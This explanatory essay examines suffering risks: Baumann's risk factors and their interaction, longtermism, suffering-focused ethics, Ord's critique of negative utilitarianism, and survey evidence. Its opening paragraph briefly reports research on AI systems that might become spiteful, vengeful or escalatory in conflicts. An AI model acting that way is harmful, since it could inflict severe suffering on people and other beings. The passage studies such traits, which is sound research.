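A model that gives bad answers in a chat is still far from causing an s-risk. Taylor's *Measurement Research Agenda* lists traits that could lead AI systems to cause suffering in a conflict, such as spite, vengefulness, a taste for risk, and a tendency to make large threats or escalate. The 44 prompts test for malice and illegal advice, which may or may not correlate with these traits. Taylor is also fairly uncertain whether findings about today's models will apply to much more powerful ones. The Center on Long-Term Risk has begun to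 study spite more directly by testing whether models become spiteful after training on zero-sum games, but it has not published the results.

### Are two factors more than twice as bad as one?

Baumann thinks risk factors are worse in combination because a society can often make up for a single weakness, for instance by enforcing basic rules when few people care about suffering. In 2019 he guessed that a world with all four factors would be more than four times as bad as a world with only one, and he also claims that two factors are more than twice as bad as one.

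Suppose the probability of an s-risk is 0.1% with neither of two factors and 0.5% with either one alone. If their effects add up, each factor contributes 0.4 percentage points, and the probability with both is 0.9%, slightly less than twice 0.5%. If their effects multiply, each factor makes an s-risk five times as likely, and the probability with both is 2.5%. Of these two cases, only the second meets Baumann's condition.

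Multiplying makes sense if each factor disables a separate safeguard and an s-risk happens only when all the safeguards fail. Technology fits this especially well, since the other factors can hardly cause astronomical suffering without it. But the effects cannot keep multiplying indefinitely, because four such factors would bring the probability to 62.5% and a fifth would push it above 100%. Some factors may also weaken others. For instance, a global dictator would end wars between states, so a world with both dangers might not be much worse than a world with the dictator alone.

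Baumann also claims that most of the expected harm from s-risks lies in futures where several factors coincide. Such futures may be rare, so this claim does not follow just from the factors' effects multiplying. The table shows how the total risk divides up in the same example, if the effects multiply and the two factors are independent.

| Share of total risk from futures with | Each factor has a 50% chance | Each factor has a 10% chance |
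|---|---|---|
| Neither factor | 3% | 41% |
| One factor | 28% | 46% |
| Both factors | 69% | 13% |

With these numbers, if the factors are independent, futures with both account for most of the risk only when each factor has at least about a one-in-three chance. Correlation lowers that threshold. If each factor has a 10% chance but the presence of one raises the chance of the other to 60%, futures with both account for 54% of the risk. Even if the factors are independent and rare, those futures account for 59% of the expected suffering if an s-risk is ten times as large when both are present.

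There are good reasons to expect some correlation between the risk factors. Malevolent leaders can start wars, wars can bring extremists to power, and both make it harder to cooperate on preventing s-risks. Nobody has measured how strong these links are, so Baumann's claim is plausible but unproven.

If he is right, neglect adds the most risk in futures that are already dangerous. Suppose one of the two factors in the example is a lack of prevention and the other is conflict. In a peaceful world, adequate prevention lowers the risk from 0.5% to 0.1%, or by 0.4 percentage points. In a world with conflict, it lowers the risk from 2.5% to 0.5%, or by 2 points, which is five times as much.

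This assumes that prevention still works when conditions are bad. Baumann is fairly hopeful that it would if many thoughtful and influential people tried. But a sadistic dictator would probably not let them try, so they would have to act before one took power. Althaus and Baumann suggest developing hard-to-cheat tests for malevolent traits, which could help screen future heads of government and chief executives.

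## Should preventing the worst outcomes take priority?

Even if neglect makes s-risks more likely, people with limited time and money may have better things to do than prevent them. In his 2020 essay, Baumann rests the case for giving s-risks priority on three premises:

- Longtermism: we should try to improve the long-term future rather than help those alive now.
- Suffering focus: preventing severe suffering should come before other goals, such as a flourishing future for humanity.
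- Worst-case focus: guarding against the worst outcomes is the most effective way to reduce expected future suffering.

People who reject one of these premises will probably work on something else. Those who reject longtermism might campaign against today's factory farms, those who reject the suffering focus might try to prevent human extinction, and those who reject the worst-case focus might try to abolish the ordinary suffering that would otherwise continue for centuries. Baumann treats each premise as a matter of degree and notes that some projects, such as improving the political system, seem worthwhile on almost any view.

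### Can anyone steer the far future?

The argument for longtermism is that suffering is just as bad if it happens later, and far more individuals will probably live in the future than are alive today. The main objection is that we may be unable to help them. People who try to influence the next few centuries cannot see whether they are succeeding. Later generations can undo most of what they achieve, and may be better placed to solve the problems.

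Baumann also describes an objection to longtermism based on the size of the future. If a million times as many people will live in the future as live now, a million times as much is at stake. But if everyone has equal influence over how the future goes, each person's influence is a million times smaller, and the two effects cancel out. Baumann replies that influence is probably unequal, because people alive now can influence their successors, who cannot influence them.

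As a middle ground, he suggests trying to improve the state of civilisation one or two centuries from now and hoping that the benefits last. Another option is to invest money until better opportunities arise. According to Rozas, Baumann also argues in his book that neglect is a reason for optimism, because pioneering work in such a neglected area is very likely to be effective. That may be true of a field where the first few people can recognise the best opportunities, but it is less clear for one where they cannot check their results.

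A more radical objection, which led Jesse Clifton to resign from the Center on Long-Term Risk, is that we are clueless about whether our actions do more good or harm in the long run. *The Cluelessness Objection*, from an online textbook on utilitarianism, describes the natural response of choosing whatever has the highest expected value. This works well when we have some idea of the odds, but it doesn't help people who cannot say whether a project is more likely to backfire than to succeed.

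In *A virtue-based approach to reducing suffering given long-term cluelessness* and an earlier essay, Vinding doubts that we are completely clueless but considers what would follow if we were. Suppose someone gives 95% weight to a moral view that counts all consequences and 5% to one that counts only those we can realistically estimate. If the first view gives no guidance, the second can determine their choice, however little weight it has. In one of his illustrative models, 99% of the value we can influence lies within the next 700 years.

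He adds that we can also ask what a compassionate person would do. If a general can stop his soldiers from torturing people, he should, even if he has no idea how this will affect the next million years.

This is a good reason to keep trying to reduce suffering, but a weaker reason to work on s-risks. The consequences we can estimate best are mostly near-term, so the view with 5% weight might favour fighting factory farming today. What it favours could also depend on how far ahead we estimate consequences. For example, a ban on cages in one country helps hens this year, but over twenty years it might move production to countries with worse farms.

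### Does suffering matter more than happiness?

In an introduction to suffering-focused ethics, the philosopher Simon Knutsson and Vinding argue that relieving severe suffering is urgent in a way that creating happiness is not. If we fail to help someone who is starving, there is a victim with a complaint against us, but nobody is worse off than before if we fail to give more pleasure to someone whose life has no problems, or to create another happy person. They also doubt that happiness can make up for suffering that its victim finds unbearable and never agreed to.

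The best-known objection concerns negative utilitarianism, the view that we should simply minimise suffering. In *Negative Utilitarianism*, R. N. Smart (1958) imagined a ruler with a weapon that could instantly and painlessly destroy the human race. Since people will suffer if they go on living, a ruler who wanted only to minimise suffering should use it, a conclusion most people find monstrous.

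Knutsson (2019), in *The world destruction argument*, replies that traditional utilitarianism, which maximises happiness minus suffering, has similar implications. On that view, it would be right to kill everyone if we could replace them with beings who were slightly better off in total. In some cases, only the traditional view implies that the killing is right. Say that everyone's future on Earth would contain 100 units of happiness and 40 of suffering, while their replacements would have 1,000 and 900. The balance rises from 60 to 100, so a traditional utilitarian should make the switch, but a negative utilitarian should not, because there would be far more suffering.

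Knutsson's reply works against people who reject negative utilitarianism in favour of traditional utilitarianism. It does not make Smart's conclusion more acceptable, and it gives someone who thinks killing violates people's rights no reason to adopt either theory. But such a person can still give priority to suffering because, as Knutsson and Vinding point out, many suffering-focused views include rights or duties that forbid killing.

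### Ord's case against negative utilitarianism

The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* (2013), distinguishes several versions of the theory and objects to each.

| Version | Claim | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute | Only suffering counts. | Reducing a joyful utopia to a life of muzak and potatoes would not matter. |
| Lexical | Happiness counts, but no amount of it outweighs any suffering. | We should give up the utopia to prevent one pinprick. |
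| Lexical threshold | No amount of happiness outweighs suffering above some threshold. | At some point, a tiny addition to suffering must become infinitely worse. |
| Weak | Suffering counts more than happiness, at some exchange rate. | We should prevent some trade-offs that benefit everyone. |

The objection to a threshold imagines 100 levels of pain above a pinprick, each barely worse than the one below, with extreme agony at the top. If each step makes the pain at most twice as bad, the agony is at most about a million trillion trillion times as bad as the pinprick. That number is finite, so if some happiness can outweigh a pinprick, enough happiness should be able to outweigh the agony. To avoid this conclusion, one has to say that some step makes the pain infinitely worse. Ord finds this very unintuitive but can imagine people accepting it. They might say it happens when the victim can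 no longer bear the pain, though it would be odd if a barely noticeable step made the pain infinitely worse.

Ord argues against the weak version by imagining that everyone wants to accept 5 units of suffering in return for 10 units of happiness, as people do on a small scale when they go to the gym. If suffering counts three times as much as happiness, the suffering outweighs the happiness by 15 to 10, and we should stop them from making the trade even though it would benefit every one of them.

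This is a strong objection to overruling people's choices about their own lives. It has less force when some individuals suffer for the benefit of others, as animals do in factory farms and artificial minds might in the future. In the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of Ord's "Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian"*, Vinding considers such cases and argues that classical utilitarians must accept any amount of extreme suffering if it makes enough happy people even happier.

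Ord also writes that no mainstream philosopher has ever supported negative utilitarianism. Vinding responds by listing philosophers who held it or a similar view, and Knutsson (2016) criticises Ord for making strong claims without pointing readers to publications that challenge them. More importantly, Vinding notes that many philosophers who are not utilitarians think suffering matters more than happiness.

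### Is a special view of suffering necessary?

People can also prioritize preventing suffering without thinking that it matters more than an equal amount of happiness. Ord considers it "perfectly reasonable" for a classical utilitarian to focus on suffering in the many cases where this is more effective. If the same donation could prevent 10 units of suffering or create 5 units of happiness, classical utilitarians and utilitarians who give suffering extra weight should both prevent the suffering. If it could create 20 units of happiness instead, only someone who gave suffering more than twice as much weight as happiness would still choose to prevent the suffering.

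Much therefore depends on how the future is likely to go. Besides the chance that technology will make suffering easier to avoid, Baumann gives two reasons for optimism: few people want to do harm, and the world has improved by many measures. But he considers this weak evidence, and factory farming has grown rapidly over the same period. The more likely a moral catastrophe seems, the more moral views will support trying to prevent it.

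An intermediate position, which philosophers call the Asymmetry, holds that creating a miserable person is bad but creating a happy person is neutral. Baumann suggests that this view combined with longtermism could be enough to justify a focus on s-risks, since creating extra happy lives in the far future would not be a competing goal.

### What most people think

Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022), in *Population ethical intuitions*, ran nine online experiments with 5,776 participants. In the first, participants imagined a world of 1,000 people, some of whom constantly felt as if they were falling in love and the rest as if they were being tortured. They then said what percentage would have to be happy for it to be better that this world existed. The average answer was about 75%, or three happy people for every unhappy one.

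Torture may be more intense than falling in love, so a later experiment with 278 people used mild feelings and told participants that the good and bad ones were equally intense. The average answer fell to about 62% happy people, or roughly 1.5 for every unhappy one. The most common answer was 51%, which is what a classical utilitarian would say. So people on average give suffering somewhat more weight than happiness, but many give it no extra weight.

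Other ways of asking produced very different results. In one case, 157 participants considered adding one person to a world of a million people who felt neither good nor bad. They thought an extremely happy person would improve it about as much as an extremely unhappy person would make it worse. But the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* describes a pilot study in which 172 participants wanted about 100 happy people for every unhappy one before they would press a button to create a new world.

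The Center for Reducing Suffering relies most on an experiment about population size. Participants preferred 10,000 happy people to 1,000, but they preferred 1 billion happy people to 10 billion. When the people were unhappy, participants always preferred the smaller population, and more strongly as the numbers grew. The Center infers that most people would rather prevent a huge miserable population than create a huge happy one, and that democratic governments should reflect this preference if they represent their voters. However, the experiment included no populations of astronomical size, and some participants may have worried about overcrowding despite instructions not to.

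People's intuitions can also contradict each other. In another experiment, Caviola and colleagues described a world of 1,000 people in the worst suffering imaginable. Participants tended to think the world would be better if it also contained another 1,000 people who suffered slightly less, apparently because this reduced the average suffering. But when the researchers asked directly about adding such people, participants said it was bad. Asking them to think carefully made them pay somewhat more attention to the total suffering.

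These experiments show that giving suffering extra weight is not an eccentric view, but they cannot show that it is correct, because most participants had probably never thought about such questions and their answers depended heavily on the wording. A ratio of three to one also wouldn't settle what to work on. Someone with that view could be glad that a future with ten happy people for every unhappy one exists, and still think a donation is best spent helping the unhappy ones.

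### Three possible futures

Longtermism and a suffering focus together imply that we should reduce future suffering, but not that we should concentrate on the worst cases. Baumann explains this further step by comparing three futures. In the first, better technology and morals have eliminated severe suffering. In the second, there is about as much suffering as now. Factory farms or something like them still operate, and wild animals still get no help. The third contains suffering on an astronomical scale. People with a worst-case focus think the difference between the second and third futures is so much larger than the difference between the first and second that preventing the third matters most, even though it is less likely.

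For example, suppose a future like today contains 1 unit of suffering and the astronomical future contains 10,000. If the astronomical future has a 0.1% chance of happening, it contributes 10 units of expected suffering. A future like today contributes at most 1 unit, even if it is almost certain.

But this does not tell us what to do, because one future may be much easier to change than the other. Suppose a project would lower the probability of the astronomical future from 0.1% to 0.099%, preventing 0.1 units of expected suffering. If the same money could instead shift 20 percentage points of probability from a future like today to one without suffering, it would prevent 0.2 units, or twice as much. The first project would have to lower the risk below 0.098% to be the better choice. Baumann acknowledges that s-risks may be much harder to reduce than suffering on a smaller scale.

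The model also leaves out everything between the second and third futures. If there were a 20% chance of a future with 100 times as much suffering as today, that future would contribute 20 units of expected suffering, twice as much as the astronomical future. Baumann says it is unclear how much of future suffering lies in the worst cases, and his analysis supports a moderate but not exclusive focus on them.

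### How likely are the worst outcomes?

According to Rozas, Baumann puts the probability of an s-risk at no less than 0.1%. Nobody has calculated such a figure from data, and estimates depend on which outcomes they count. 80,000 Hours thinks the future could well contain far more suffering than all of history. But it thinks outcomes worse than extinction are very unlikely, and much less likely than extinction.

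Agents generally seek happiness and avoid suffering, so there may be strong incentives to prevent the worst outcomes. This is reassuring about people who have the power to protect themselves, but pigs also try to avoid suffering and are still kept in factory farms. 80,000 Hours mentions a possible asymmetry in the other direction, since a flourishing future might require many things to go right together, such as justice and beauty as well as happiness, while extreme suffering is bad on almost any view and may be simpler to bring about.

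S-risks could deserve more attention than extinction even if extinction is much more likely. If extinction is 100 times as likely, for example, lowering either risk by the same proportion does equal good when the s-risk is 100 times as bad. People who think that extinction mainly prevents happy lives, and who give those lives little weight, will find it easy to believe that an s-risk is that much worse, but others may not.

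The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Non-Negligible* argues that s-risks are too likely to ignore, because they could happen in many separate ways. If digital minds turned out to be impossible, for instance, people could still expand factory farming or set up oppressive regimes. If ten independent pathways each had a 0.1% chance of leading to an s-risk, the chance that at least one would do so would be almost 1%. The article adds that the same kinds of causes have led to mass suffering before.

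The strength of this argument depends on how likely each pathway is. If each of the ten has a one-in-a-billion chance, together they have only a one-in-100-million chance. The pathways may also overlap, since several might require humanity to settle space, and counting them as independent would then overstate the total. The historical precedents are better evidence than the number of pathways, although they show only that suffering can become widespread, not that it will become astronomical.

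### Do tiny probabilities take over?

Rozas raises a further problem, which philosophers call fanaticism. Always maximising expected value can make a very unlikely outcome our top priority if it is bad enough, so whoever imagined the largest catastrophe would set everyone's priorities. A one-in-a-trillion chance of a billion billion times today's suffering would amount to a million units of expected suffering, compared with 10 in the earlier example.

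In a famous version of the problem, a stranger asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for money and promises him an infinite sum tomorrow. If Pascal thinks there is any chance that the stranger is telling the truth, the expected gain is infinite, yet it seems foolish to pay. One solution is to ignore extremely small probabilities. The Center for Reducing Suffering admits that any cut-off would be somewhat arbitrary, but argues that s-risks are likely enough to exceed a reasonable one.

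That answers the objection for s-risks as a whole, but not necessarily for any one person's work. If the total risk is 1% and a researcher's career reduces it by a millionth of its size, the chance that this career prevents a catastrophe is only one in 100 million. However, people do not usually consider voting in a national election irrational, even though the chance of deciding the result can also be tiny.

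Rozas responds differently. He defines s-risks more broadly, so people who reject fanaticism can work on those that are less severe but more likely. He admits nobody has yet found a good alternative to expected value theory. He also says Baumann overlooks the problem in his book, though Baumann's 2020 essay had already warned of the fine line between taking expected values seriously and falling for Pascal's kind of reasoning.

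### Baumann's verdict

Baumann is wary of treating a plausible assumption as certain. Someone who gives each of the three premises a 70% chance of being right, and treats them as independent, should give only a 34% chance to all three being right. He also suggests that wishful thinking has a counterpart that works in the opposite direction, an illusion of control that may lead people who work on s-risks to overestimate their influence.

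He considers all three premises "plausible, but not unassailable" and accepts moderate versions of them. He concludes that s-risks deserve priority to a moderate degree, and that further work on them is valuable but not orders of magnitude more valuable than other work. People who are good at abstract, interdisciplinary research may have a particular reason to work on s-risks, because few others have the necessary skills.
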